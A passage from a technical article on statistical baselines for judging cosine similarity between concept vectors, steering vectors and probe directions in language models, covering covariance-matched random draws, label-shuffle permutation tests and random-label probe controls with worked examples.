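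variance of the cosine ≈ v'Sv / trace(S)

The average variance per direction is trace(S)/d, so the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is 1/sqrt(d) times the square root of the ratio of the variance along v to that average. In 4,096 dimensions, if v lies along a direction with four times the average variance, the standard deviation doubles to 0.031, and a cosine similarity of 0.15 is 4.8 standard deviations from zero. If the variance along v is a quarter of the average, the standard deviation halves to 0.0078, and 0.15 is 19 standard deviations from zero.

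Correcting for anisotropy can therefore make a cosine look either less or more surprising. In the space where one direction carries 20% of the variance, if v is that direction, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.40 and a cosine of 0.15 means very little. If v is perpendicular to that direction, the standard deviation is about 0.014, slightly less than 1/sqrt(d), and 0.15 is more than ten standard deviations from zero. The two-vector formula, trace(S²)/trace(S)², is the average of the fixed-vector formula over random choices of v from the same covariance, so it can be badly wrong for a particular v.

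Activations often vary little along probe directions, because probes cancel variation unrelated to the concept. In the invented two-dimensional model, the activations have a variance of 0.5 along the probe direction (1, −1) and 2 along the difference-in-means vector (2, 0), and the average over all directions is 1.5. A null distribution that suits the difference-in-means vector would be too wide for the probe direction.

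### Drawing covariance-matched directions

A researcher can generate the covariance-matched null by drawing from a Gaussian with the measured covariance, as follows:

1. Record n activations at the same layer and token position as the concept vectors, using texts that do not depend on either concept.
2. Subtract their mean, and arrange the results as a matrix X with n rows and d columns.
3. Draw n independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiply each row of X by its own number and add up the rows.
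4. Scale the sum to length 1. This is one random direction.
5. Compute the cosine between two such directions, or between one of them and a fixed concept vector. Repeat several thousand times.

The weighted sum in the third step has the same covariance as the recorded activations, apart from an overall scale that the fourth step removes. Using this sum also avoids calculating the eigenvectors of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

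A small sample of activations makes the null distribution too wide, because draws based on n activations stay within an n-dimensional subspace, however many coordinates the model has. For Gaussian data, a sample of n raises the estimate of one over the effective dimension by about 1/n. If the true effective dimension is 368, a sample of 250 activations gives an estimate of about 149. A cosine of 0.15 would then appear 1.8 standard deviations from zero instead of 2.9. A sample of 10,000 gives an estimate of about 355, which is close enough for most purposes.

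Estimating small p-values also takes many draws. *Gamma Mixture Modeling for Cosine Similarity in Small Language Models* (2025) notes that a null distribution built directly from the cosines between text embeddings needs a large dataset to be accurate in the tail, and proposes fitting a mathematical curve to fewer cosines instead. Small p-values from such a curve are only as accurate as its fit in the tail, where few of the data lie.

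A test on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, shows how much the choice of null matters. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what each layer adds to the activation with what the next layer adds. The average cosine was about −0.2, which suggests that each layer partly undoes the work of the one before. The paper counts any cosine of −0.1 or lower as a correction. Under the isotropic null, −0.1 is a six-sigma event, meaning six standard deviations from zero. Under a second null, with vectors drawn independently from the measured outputs of the two layers, a typical correction was only about a three-sigma event. If −0.1 counts as typical and the second null is centred near zero, its standard deviation is about 0.033, roughly twice the isotropic value. The running example's 0.15 would then be about 4.5 standard deviations from zero.

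Neuroscientists used covariance-matched draws before language-model researchers did. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another while the animals prepared to reach for a target and then reached. For each phase, they found the ten directions along which the neurons' joint activity varied most. They then divided the variance during preparation that the ten movement directions captured by the most that any ten directions could capture. The result was close to zero, so the two phases used nearly perpendicular sets of directions.

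Elsayed and colleagues asked whether this could happen by chance. Ten uniformly random directions among 127 neurons capture on average 10/127, or 8%, of the variance, which is already low. Random directions drawn according to the neurons' covariance should capture more, because they favour the high-variance directions. The overlap in the real data was significantly lower than in 10,000 random sets drawn this way (p < 0.001). *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* also reports an overlap far below that of randomly drawn subspaces, in both recordings and a simulated network. The covariance-matched null supported the claim that two sets of directions are unusually different, which would have been harder to support with a uniform null.

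### Which covariance to match

Elsayed and colleagues estimated the covariance from the whole task so that the random draws could include directions from either phase. A researcher comparing concept vectors also has to choose which data to estimate the covariance from, and there are three main options.

The covariance of the activations is the simplest to measure, and it suits difference-in-means vectors built from two separate groups of texts. If a researcher split one collection of texts into two groups at random, the difference between the group means would have a covariance proportional to that of the activations. The difference would also be close to Gaussian, because each mean averages over many texts. The covariance should be measured on texts similar to those used to build the concept vectors, since activations on computer code, for example, may vary along quite different directions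 from activations on film reviews.

For concept vectors built from matched pairs, such as the same question with the answers "Yes" and "No", the covariance of the paired differences suits a random baseline better than the covariance of the raw activations. Both sides of a pair share the question's topic, so much of the variance from topic cancels. The directions that remain can be quite different from those that dominate the raw activations. The researcher should subtract the average difference before computing the covariance, because that average is the concept vector itself and leaving it in would pull the random draws towards it.

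Two concepts usually have two different sets of pairs, with covariances S₁ and S₂. The same derivation then gives a variance for the cosine of approximately

trace(S₁S₂) / (trace(S₁) trace(S₂))

The null distribution is wide when the two sets of differences vary mostly along the same few directions, and it can be narrower than the isotropic null when they vary along separate directions.

The third candidate is the covariance of the rows of the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last layer's activation into a score for each possible next token. The matrix has one row of d numbers per token. This covariance makes sense for vectors built from those rows, such as the row for "queen" minus the row for "king", but is harder to justify for vectors from the middle of a network. In Oskin's models, the attention mechanism's output at each layer was 75 to 96 degrees away from the model's final output,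 measured through the unembedding. Random vectors drawn with this covariance could therefore favour directions that the middle layers hardly use.

The candidate covariances can give quite different standard deviations for the random cosine, and no theorem identifies the right covariance for every concept vector. If a cosine of 0.15 is surprising under one covariance and ordinary under another, a researcher should report both results.

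Random vectors drawn with the right covariance still miss some ways in which unrelated concepts can have similar vectors, because the draws are independent. Patrawala and colleagues point out that independence is a false assumption for their layers, since each layer's input includes the previous layer's output. They therefore looked for other evidence. They found that the negative cosines were absent early in training and appeared later, and that changing the strength of one layer's output changed how strongly the next layer opposed it.

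The vectors for French text and sarcasm have a similar problem, because both partly encode text length. Suppose the length direction carries 1% of the variance of the activations and the rest is spread evenly. The covariance-matched null then has a standard deviation of 0.018, and the two vectors' cosine of 0.15 is still about eight standard deviations from zero. Two independent draws are as likely to point opposite ways along the length direction as the same way, whereas the two concept vectors point the same way.

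## Shuffling the labels of a difference-in-means vector

Unlike the covariance-matched null, the label-shuffle null uses the researcher's own texts. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels and recomputes the concept vector each time. Each result is a direction that the same procedure produces from meaningless labels, and the cosines of these directions form the null distribution.

### Flipping pairs and permuting labels

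Many concept datasets consist of matched pairs, such as one question with an honest and a dishonest answer. Swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of its difference, so a researcher can shuffle the labels by flipping signs:

1. For each of the n pairs, subtract the activation without the concept from the activation with it. This gives the differences d₁, …, d_n, and their average is the real concept vector.
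2. Toss a fair coin for each pair, and multiply its difference by 1 or −1 accordingly.
3. Average the n signed differences. This is one shuffled vector.
4. Compute the cosine again with the shuffled vector in place of the real one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times, and count the shuffled cosines that are at least as large as the observed one. Call this count b.
6. Compute p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

The shuffles don't require running the model again. The cosine between a shuffled vector and a fixed vector u depends only on the dot products of the pair differences with u and with one another. For 128 pairs, these dot products fit in a small table, and a laptop can run a million shuffles in seconds.

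If the texts do not come in pairs, the researcher pools the activations from both groups, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and subtracts one mean from the other. The invented two-dimensional model has four reviews, with activations (3, 1) and (5, 3) for the cheerful ones and (1, 1) and (3, 3) for the gloomy ones. There are six ways to label two of the four as cheerful. The true labels give (2, 0) and their reverse gives (−2, 0). Two other labellings give (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the remaining two give the zero vector, whose cosine is undefined but which practically never occurs in real data. Shuffled vectors tend to lie along directions in which the data already vary, as (2, 2) and (−2, −2) do here, since reviews of the same sentiment differ along that diagonal.

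The shuffle should match how the data were collected. With matched pairs, topic cancels in the real vector, but permuting labels across pairs would add topic differences to the shuffled vectors. Measurements may also share a source, such as ten prompts written from the same template. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* handles this by computing one difference per cluster of related measurements and flipping the sign of the whole cluster.

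### The smallest p-value that B shuffles allow

If the labels are meaningless, the observed cosine is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, which are the observed cosine and the cosines from B shuffles. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 shuffles, 0.001 with 999 and 0.0001 with 9,999.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show the problem with computing b/B instead. In their example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, around 30 of them get a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can change. Similarly, if a researcher compared 1,000 unrelated concept vectors with one another, using 1,000 shuffles per pair, about 500 of the 499,500 pairs would have a p-value of zero.

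Adding 1 to both counts fixes this, but the number of shuffles then limits how small the p-value can be. Bringing one of 499,500 pairs below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction takes about ten million shuffles for that pair. Luo and colleagues ran into this limit when they compared a steering vector with three families of random directions and required a corrected p-value below 0.01. With 100 draws per family, the smallest corrected value was 3/101, or 0.03, so no result could have met their standard. They used 320 draws in the main experiment.

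The number of possible labellings also limits how small the p-value can be. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ sign patterns, and reversing every sign reverses the cosine with a fixed vector. A two-sided test therefore cannot give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ, as *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations (2026)* notes for sign-flip tests in general. This minimum is 0.0078 for 8 pairs and about 0.000002 for 20.

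Random shuffles can also repeat one another or reproduce the true labels, which makes the formula's p-value slightly too large. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original labelling. For two groups of five and 100 random shuffles, none of which reaches the observed value, Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact p-value of 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099. With hundreds of texts, the difference is negligible.

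### Exchangeability, and a dataset that breaks it

These p-values depend on exchangeability, the assumption that reassigning the labels leaves the distribution of the data unchanged if the null hypothesis is true. For paired data, this means that flipping the signs of any of the differences gives a set as probable as the original. The differences need not be normally distributed or independent of one another. If the assumption holds and the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time.

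The labels in a pair are not exchangeable if each label always goes with the same answer letter. Many steering datasets use multiple-choice questions. *Sweep Less, Steer More (2026)* describes the usual construction, in which each response is "(A)" or "(B)" and the researcher records the activation at the letter. If the honest answer is always (A) and the dishonest answer always (B), every difference contains the model's representation of A minus its representation of B. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of that component, even in a model with no representation of honesty.

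Suppose, with invented numbers, that 250 honesty pairs and 250 politeness pairs both have this flaw, in a model with 4,096 coordinates. Each difference has a component of length 1 along the letter direction and a random remainder of length 4 that reflects neither concept. Averaging leaves the letter component at 1 and shrinks the remainder to 4/sqrt(250), or 0.25. The two concept vectors have a cosine of about 0.94, because both point mostly along the letter direction. The shuffled cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the test gives the smallest p-value it can. The researcher would conclude that honesty and politeness are almost the same concept, although neither vector reflects its concept.

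*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that real vectors can absorb answer letters in this way. The researchers built steering vectors for judgements of social behaviour in four language models, always with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. With the original letters, steering raised the score of the intended answer relative to the alternative by 4.63. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, steering still raised the relative score of the original letter by 3.00, but lowered that of the intended meaning by 0.33. Steering favoured the original letter over the intended meaning under all five reassignments, although on another dataset of social judgements its effect depended more on the meaning than on the letter.

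A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96.3% of the effect on the letters. If two unrelated concept vectors each had a component of this relative size pointing the same way and were otherwise orthogonal, their cosine would be about 0.15, as in the running example.

The remedy is to randomise the order when building the dataset, so that the honest answer is (A) in half the pairs and (B) in the rest. The letter component then changes sign from pair to pair and mostly averages out. Shuffling can't repair a dataset that was built with a fixed order. The sycophancy pairs that Luo and colleagues used have a similar flaw, because the response with the desired behaviour always begins with "No" and the other with "Yes". They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether swapping the two is harmless.

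### Why more data does not narrow the null

A shuffled vector is w = (ε₁d₁ + … + ε_n d_n)/n, where each ε is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average over all shuffles is zero. To find its covariance, multiply w by itself as a column times a row, written ww', and average over the signs. The products of two different signs average to zero and the square of each sign is 1, which leaves

covariance of w = M/n, where M = (d₁d₁' + … + d_n d_n')/n

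M is the covariance matrix of the pair differences, except that it does not subtract their mean. The number of pairs appears only as an overall factor of 1/n. More pairs make the shuffled vector shorter, but the cosine ignores length. Putting M/n into the variance formulas for random vectors with a given covariance therefore makes n cancel. For a fixed unit vector u, the variance of the cosine is approximately

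(u'Mu/n) / (trace(M)/n) = u'Mu / trace(M)

This is the share of the differences' squared length that lies along u. For unpaired texts, the factor is 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and it cancels in the same way.

In the example with the answer letters, using 25,000 pairs per concept instead of 250 would shorten the shuffled vectors from about 0.26 to 0.026. The standard deviation of their cosine would still be 0.06, because averaging more shuffled differences makes the noise smaller but leaves its direction just as random.

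A researcher can make the test more sensitive as the number of pairs grows by shuffling the same way but using the dot product with u instead of the cosine. Suppose that v, the average of n differences, has length 1 and a cosine of 0.15 with u, so that their dot product is also 0.15. Suppose also that the differences have a root-mean-square length of 4 and a root-mean-square component of 0.5 along u. The shuffled cosines have a standard deviation of 0.5/4 = 0.125, so 0.15 is 1.2 standard deviations from zero for any number of pairs. The shuffled dot products have a standard deviation of 0.5/sqrt(n), so the observed dot product is 3.4 standard deviations from zero with 128 pairs and 10.7 with 1,280.

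The dot-product test checks whether v's labels are associated with a consistent shift along u, and with enough pairs it detects even a trivial shift. The cosine test checks whether v points closer to u than directions made from noise usually do. A researcher who calls two directions similar needs the cosine test, and should also run the dot-product test to check that a moderate cosine isn't just a result of noisy data.

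Unlike the covariance recommended for Gaussian draws, M still contains the average difference, so the shuffled vectors are biased towards the real vector or its exact opposite. The bias is strongest when the pairs agree with one another. If all the differences were identical, every shuffled vector would point exactly along or against the real vector, so about half the shuffles would reproduce the observed cosine and the one-sided p-value would be about 0.5 for any positive cosine. Subtracting the average difference before flipping signs removes the bias, but the p-value is then only approximately valid.

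### Which vector to shuffle

A researcher can shuffle the labels of both concepts, shuffle one and keep the other, or compare one concept's shuffled vectors with its own real vector. Each choice gives a different null distribution. In the table, M₁ and M₂ are the matrices for the two concepts' pair differences, and u and v are the real directions of the first and second concepts. The variances are approximate and assume that the two concepts share no examples.

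| Design | Null hypothesis | Variance of the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle both concepts | Neither set of labels means anything | trace(M₁M₂) / (trace(M₁) trace(M₂)) |
| Shuffle the second, keep u | The second concept's labels mean nothing | u'M₂u / trace(M₂) |
| Shuffle the second, compare with v | None about two concepts; measures how far shuffled vectors resemble the real one | v'M₂v / trace(M₂) |

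Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, shuffled the labels for both vectors. They had ratings of how pleasant and how arousing thousands of words are in Polish, English and French, and ratings of how much control a word suggests in Polish and English. They placed the three languages' word vectors in one shared space and fitted a direction to each set of ratings. For the permutation test, they used a simple fit that, for a yes/no label, is the difference in means with each coordinate divided by its variance. They shuffled the ratings within each language, refitted both directions and took the cosine, 1,000 times. The p-value was below 0.001 for every pair of languages on every dimension. The observed cosines were large. Between English and Polish, the 95% interval was 0.87 to 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.64 to 0.72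 for control. These intervals are better evidence of a shared dimension than the p-values, which would have been about the same for much smaller cosines.

Shuffling both sets of labels can also raise false alarms when only one concept is real. In the space where one direction carries 20% of the variance, suppose that u is a genuine concept direction lying along it and that the second concept's labels are meaningless. The cosines between u and vectors made from those labels have a standard deviation of about 0.40. The cosines between two shuffled vectors have a standard deviation of only about 0.16, if both sets of differences vary in this way. The researcher would therefore often find a cosine far outside the null distribution, even though the second concept is noise.

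Shuffling one set of labels and keeping the other vector fixed avoids this, because u stays the same in every shuffle. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* uses this design to explain why some search engines rank machine-written passages above human-written ones. The fixed vector is the average difference between relevant and irrelevant passages in a search engine's training data, and the shuffled vector is the average difference between a machine-written passage and its human original. Randomly flipping the signs of the machine-human differences preserves their pairing and lengths, and removes only their consistent orientation from human to machine. The paper averages the cosine over 14 datasets and compares it with 1,000 shuffled averages. The observed average exceeded all of them, which gives the smallest p-value possible with 1,000 shuffles,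 0.000999. The paper uses this test because these search engines' embeddings are anisotropic, so its threshold from random vectors, 0.108, is only an idealised reference.

In the running example, whether a cosine of 0.15 is unusual depends on how much of the squared length of the second concept's pair differences lies along u. If the share is 2%, the shuffled cosines have a standard deviation of 0.14, and 0.15 is ordinary. If it is 0.1%, the standard deviation is 0.032, and 0.15 is 4.7 standard deviations from zero. The isotropic null corresponds to a share of 1/4,096, or 0.024%. Swapping the roles of the two concepts gives a different share and a different p-value, so a researcher with no reason to hold a particular one fixed should report both p-values.

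Both designs test a null hypothesis about meaningless labels, so neither tests whether two meaningful concepts are related. Most published concept vectors have labels that plainly carry information, as a probe on held-out texts would show. A small p-value means that noise from these texts would rarely produce such a cosine. The vectors for French text and sarcasm could pass either test because the labels in both datasets correlate with text length.

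Shuffling can also test the opposite hypothesis, that two datasets give the same direction. Sikora and colleagues pooled the words of two languages, shuffled which language each word belonged to, and fitted one direction to each half. If the concept has the same direction in both languages, the two halves should have a cosine near 1, and a cosine well below that between the languages' actual directions is evidence of a difference. They warn that exchangeability is only approximate in this test, because the languages differ in their word lists as well as in the meanings. A researcher who splits a concept by language or topic would face the same problem.

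### How closely shuffled vectors resemble the real one

Comparing shuffled vectors with the concept's own real vector shows whether they are as unrelated to it as a control should be, though it doesn't measure their similarity to a second concept's vector. Luo and colleagues made this comparison for their sycophancy vector, the average of 128 pair differences at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They scaled every random direction so that steering with it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. The table gives the cosines with the real vector and the number of draws that steered the model further than the real vector did.

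| Random directions | Standard deviation of the cosine | 5th to 95th percentile | Cosine of at least 0.5 | Larger steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all directions | 0.014 | −0.022 to 0.024 | 0% | 0 of 320 |
| Uniform within the top eight principal components | 0.338 | −0.554 to 0.574 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 |
| Sign flips of the 128 pairs | 0.577 | −0.873 to 0.875 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 |

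The principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. If a share s of the real vector's squared length lies within the top eight, the standard deviation is sqrt(s/8), or 0.354 when s is 1. The measured 0.338 corresponds to a share of about 91%, with a sampling error of roughly six percentage points. Nearly all of the sycophancy vector therefore lies within eight of the model's 5,120 dimensions, which is enough to make random directions from those eight resemble it.

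The sign-flipped vectors resemble it even more. Random directions in three-dimensional space would also give a standard deviation of 0.577, because every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely there. A quarter of such directions have a cosine above 0.5 with a given vector, almost exactly the share Luo and colleagues found.

They explain the size of this spread with a diagnostic they call A. It follows from the formula for a fixed vector, with the concept's own real direction v as the fixed vector:

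1. The component of a shuffled vector along v is the average of the signed components dᵢ · v. Its standard deviation is the root mean square of dᵢ · v, divided by sqrt(n).
2. The length of a shuffled vector is approximately the root mean square of the lengths ‖dᵢ‖, also divided by sqrt(n).
3. Dividing one by the other cancels sqrt(n) and gives the standard deviation of the cosine:

A = rms(dᵢ · v) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

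A² is the share of the pair differences' squared length that lies along the real concept vector v. For the sycophancy pairs, A is 0.606, so the share is 37%. If the 128 differences were pure noise spread evenly over all dimensions, A would still be about 0.09, because each difference contributes 1/128 of the average that defines v. The value 0.606 differs slightly from the measured 0.577 because the approximation treats the lengths of the shuffled vectors as constant.

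Luo and colleagues then checked A on 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer. They used sycophancy pairs in Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B and harmless-compliance pairs in Qwen3-14B, each at seven layers, with 4,000 sign-flipped vectors per combination. The standard deviations of the cosine ranged from 0.440 to 0.921. A's predictions correlated with them at 0.979, with an average error of 0.075. An earlier formula of theirs, based on signal to noise, had matched the main case by coincidence, and its correlation across the 21 combinations was only 0.26.

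Directions that more closely resembled the real vector tended to have larger steering effects. Uniformly random directions moved the model 26.5% as far as the real vector on average, directions with a cosine near 0.30 moved it 73% as far, and those with cosines near 0.90 moved it 97% as far. The exact opposite of the real vector moved the model almost as far the other way. A vector can therefore have a much larger effect than uniformly random directions without being the only direction that has that effect. These results come from a single behaviour at one layer of one model, and they pool the three families, which differ in more than their cosines. Luo and colleagues also measured the cosines only after seeing the main results and did not assign them experimentally, so the results can't show that a higher cosine by itself causes a larger effect.

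All four sign-flipped vectors that steered further than the real one had cosines of at least 0.80 with it. These four raised the p-value to 5/321, or 0.016, so the real vector missed the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. Luo and colleagues caution that the p-value is still valid despite the resemblance, because its validity depends only on exchangeability. The resemblance does limit what the test can detect, since a vector is hard to distinguish from near-copies of itself. They recommend that anyone who uses shuffled vectors as a control also report A and the distribution of the cosines with the real vector, which takes a few lines of code. The 21 combinations all come from two related series of models, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

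Averaging over shuffled vectors hides this resemblance. *How Far Can You Steer? (2026)* compared steering vectors with label-shuffled ones at 109 settings. The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction, and the shuffled ones averaged close to zero. The shuffled average would be near zero even if every shuffled vector lay close to the line through the real one, because half of them would point the opposite way. The spread of the shuffled results is more informative, but the paper treats comparisons with it as descriptive because each setting had only 20 shuffled vectors.

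The same resemblance complicates an experiment by Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*. He gave a model prompts hinting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, and looked for a direction that encoded which answer the hint named. In his strongest case, changing the model's activations along that direction affected its explanation of its answer more than changing them along a random direction matched to the data's geometry. A direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so he concluded that the evidence for a hint-specific effect was insufficient. His conclusion is sound as a standard of proof, because the result would have passed if he had used only the geometry-matched control. But if the scrambled direction happened to lie close to the real one, it would have reproduced much of the effect even if the real direction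 did encode the hint. The cosine similarity between the two directions would help distinguish these explanations.

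## Random-label baselines for probe directions

Probes and differences in means derive directions from labels in different ways, so shuffling the labels produces a different null distribution for each. Researchers first fit probes to random labels to judge the probes' accuracy, and only some of that work helps in judging their directions.

### From accuracy to direction

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo. High accuracy could mean that the activations encode grammar, or only that the probe had memorised which tag goes with which word. To distinguish the two, they built a control task by assigning each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and using that tag wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could do well only by memorising.

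A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two accuracies, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's extra 0.1 points on the real task may reflect only its greater capacity to memorise.

Two papers question random labels of this kind. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks nothing like language, because in it a word such as "love" is always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the activations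 may contain the random labels after all, because if they encode which word is present, they also encode any label that depends only on the word.

Recent control tasks follow the structure of the data more closely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve the task. States from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position.

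All these controls measure how well a probe scores when its labels are meaningless, but interpreting a cosine requires knowing the direction of such a probe's weight vector. Even a probe that performs at chance on new texts has a weight vector, which has a cosine with every other concept vector. Two probes can both be highly selective and still have a cosine, such as 0.15, that is well within the range that random labels produce.

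Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained a linear classifier to separate pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from random pictures, and used its probe direction as the concept vector. They then computed a TCAV score, the fraction of pictures in a class, such as zebras, for which a small step along the concept vector raises the network's output for that class. A random set of pictures also yields a vector, so they typically repeated the training 500 times and tested whether the mean score differed from 0.5.

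*Explaining Explainability* (2024) trains random vectors on pairs of random picture sets and compares their scores with the concept's scores. The random vectors' average score is often very close to 0.5. This is expected by symmetry, because swapping the two sets reverses the vector and turns a score of s into 1 − s. The average would be 0.5 even if individual vectors scored close to 0 or 1, so the spread of their scores matters more than the average.

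*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that a concept vector depends on the random images used and on randomness in training. *α-TCAV* (2026) reports that a vector's variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, but the variance of its TCAV score need not. Both papers measure how much repeated estimates of the same concept's vector vary. A null distribution for the cosine similarity also requires vectors trained on meaningless labels.

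Brain-imaging researchers have built null distributions for classifier weights. *Decoding the perception of pain from fMRI using multivariate pattern analysis* describes shuffling the trial labels 2,000 times and refitting the classifier each time, which gives a null distribution for the weight at every point in the brain. Fewer than 0.01% of these distributions differed detectably from a normal distribution. *Sign-Consistency Based Variable Importance for Machine Learning in Brain Imaging* uses a shortcut. When the data have far more measurements than people, the weights of a support vector machine, another linear classifier, are approximately w = By, where y is the list of labels and B is a matrix that does not depend on them. B also determines the covariance of the weights under random labels, so it is enough to derive the null distribution of a cosine.

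### The inverse covariance

The linear discriminant is the easiest probe to analyse. Let S be the covariance of the activations within each group and δ the difference between the group means. The probe direction is

w = S⁻¹δ

The discriminant is the direction that separates the group means most widely relative to the spread within the groups. Ying and colleagues found that logistic-regression probes behaved almost identically to it across their models and datasets, so it is a reasonable guide to lightly regularised probes when there is plenty of data.

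If the labels are random, the covariance of w follows in three steps:

1. The difference δ has mean zero and covariance cS, where c is 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes.
2. Multiplying δ by S⁻¹ multiplies its covariance by S⁻¹ on both sides.
3. The covariance of w is therefore S⁻¹(cS)S⁻¹ = cS⁻¹.

The difference-in-means vector has covariance cS, so the probe inverts the pattern. Take a direction with 100 times the variance of another. Random labels typically produce a mean difference 10 times as large along it, but the discriminant divides by the variance, which leaves a weight 10 times smaller. Substituting S⁻¹ into the formula for the variance of a cosine gives

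variance of the cosine ≈ trace(S⁻²) / trace(S⁻¹)²

In the 4,096-dimensional example where one direction carries 20% of the variance, the cosine similarity between two difference-in-means vectors computed from random labels has a standard deviation of about 0.20, or 0.16 in Gaussian draws. For two discriminant probes, the standard deviation is about 0.016, because the probes put almost no weight on the dominant direction and spread their weights evenly over the other 4,095. A cosine of 0.15 is less than one standard deviation from zero for the difference-in-means vectors but 9.6 standard deviations for the probes, even though both baselines use random labels on the same activations.

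The null distribution can also be wider for probes than for difference-in-means vectors. Suppose that ten of the 4,096 directions have a thousandth of the variance of the others, which all have equal variance. The ten directions barely affect difference-in-means vectors, so the null standard deviation of their cosines stays at 0.016. The discriminant puts most of its weight on those ten directions, so the null standard deviation of its cosines is about 0.22.

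Real activations have many low-variance directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an effective dimension below 100 in an 8,192-dimensional space. This implies that the cosine similarity between difference-in-means vectors built from random labels has a standard deviation of at least 0.10. According to the paper, the low-variance dimensions can also hide a genuine similarity between two probe directions.

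### Regularisation and sample size

Most probes include a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression, which fits the labels as numbers and penalises the squared length of w, gives

w ∝ (S + κI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix and κ is the penalty divided by the number of examples. In the invented two-dimensional model, the reviews within each group have a variance of 2 along the diagonal (1, 1) and no variance along (1, −1). A tiny κ gives almost exactly the probe direction (1, −1), and κ = 1 gives (2, −1). As κ grows further, the direction approaches the difference-in-means vector (2, 0).

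The null distribution has the same two extremes. With random labels, the variance of w along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ is proportional to λ/(λ + κ)², which is close to 1/λ when κ is small and proportional to λ when κ is large. The table applies this to the case where one direction carries 20% of the variance and there are many more examples than dimensions. Its values come from the approximate formula, which overstates the widest ones.

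| κ as a multiple of the dominant direction's variance | Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.15 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | 0.016 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 0.061 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| Very large (difference in means) | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Sample size affects the null for probes, though it cancels out for difference-in-means steering vectors. For probes, κ is the penalty divided by the number of examples. With a fixed penalty, 100 times as many examples would move a probe from the row for κ = 10 to the row for κ = 0.1, and the null would become about ten times narrower.

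Logistic regression has no such formula, but a very heavy penalty also pushes its weights towards the difference in means. Researchers usually choose the penalty by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and keeping the penalty whose fit best predicts the rest. Random labels can't be predicted from the data, so cross-validation will often select a heavier penalty for them than for the real labels.

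A researcher then has to decide whether the shuffled probes should reuse the real probe's penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reuses it, which keeps the control probes comparable with the real one. Choosing a new penalty for each shuffle follows the logic of the permutation test more strictly, because the real labels influenced the original choice. The two options can give null distributions of quite different widths, so a careful researcher would report both.

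With fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse and an unpenalised probe can fit any labels perfectly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had this problem, with 100 prompts and activations of 8,192 coordinates. An unpenalised probe of this kind lies in the space spanned by its training activations, so probes for two concepts trained on the same 100 prompts lie in the same space of at most 100 dimensions. Under random labels, their cosine has a standard deviation of at least 0.10, compared with 0.011 under the isotropic null. A cosine of 0.15 would then be at most 1.5 standard deviations from zero.

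Adding texts doesn't always reduce the spread of cosines between random-label probes. Suppose the activations are isotropic with 4,096 coordinates, and a researcher fits two unpenalised probes to two random labellings of the same texts. The standard deviation of their cosine is 0.10 with 100 texts and 0.031 with 2,048, but it rises to 0.052 with 4,500 before falling to 0.016 with 40,960. The rise occurs because, when the number of texts is close to the number of dimensions, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and the probe's weights along them become very large. A moderate penalty removes most of the peak. If the two concepts have separate texts, the standard deviation is 0.016 at all of these sizes, so the shuffles have to preserve any overlap between the datasets.

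### Refitting the probe in every shuffle

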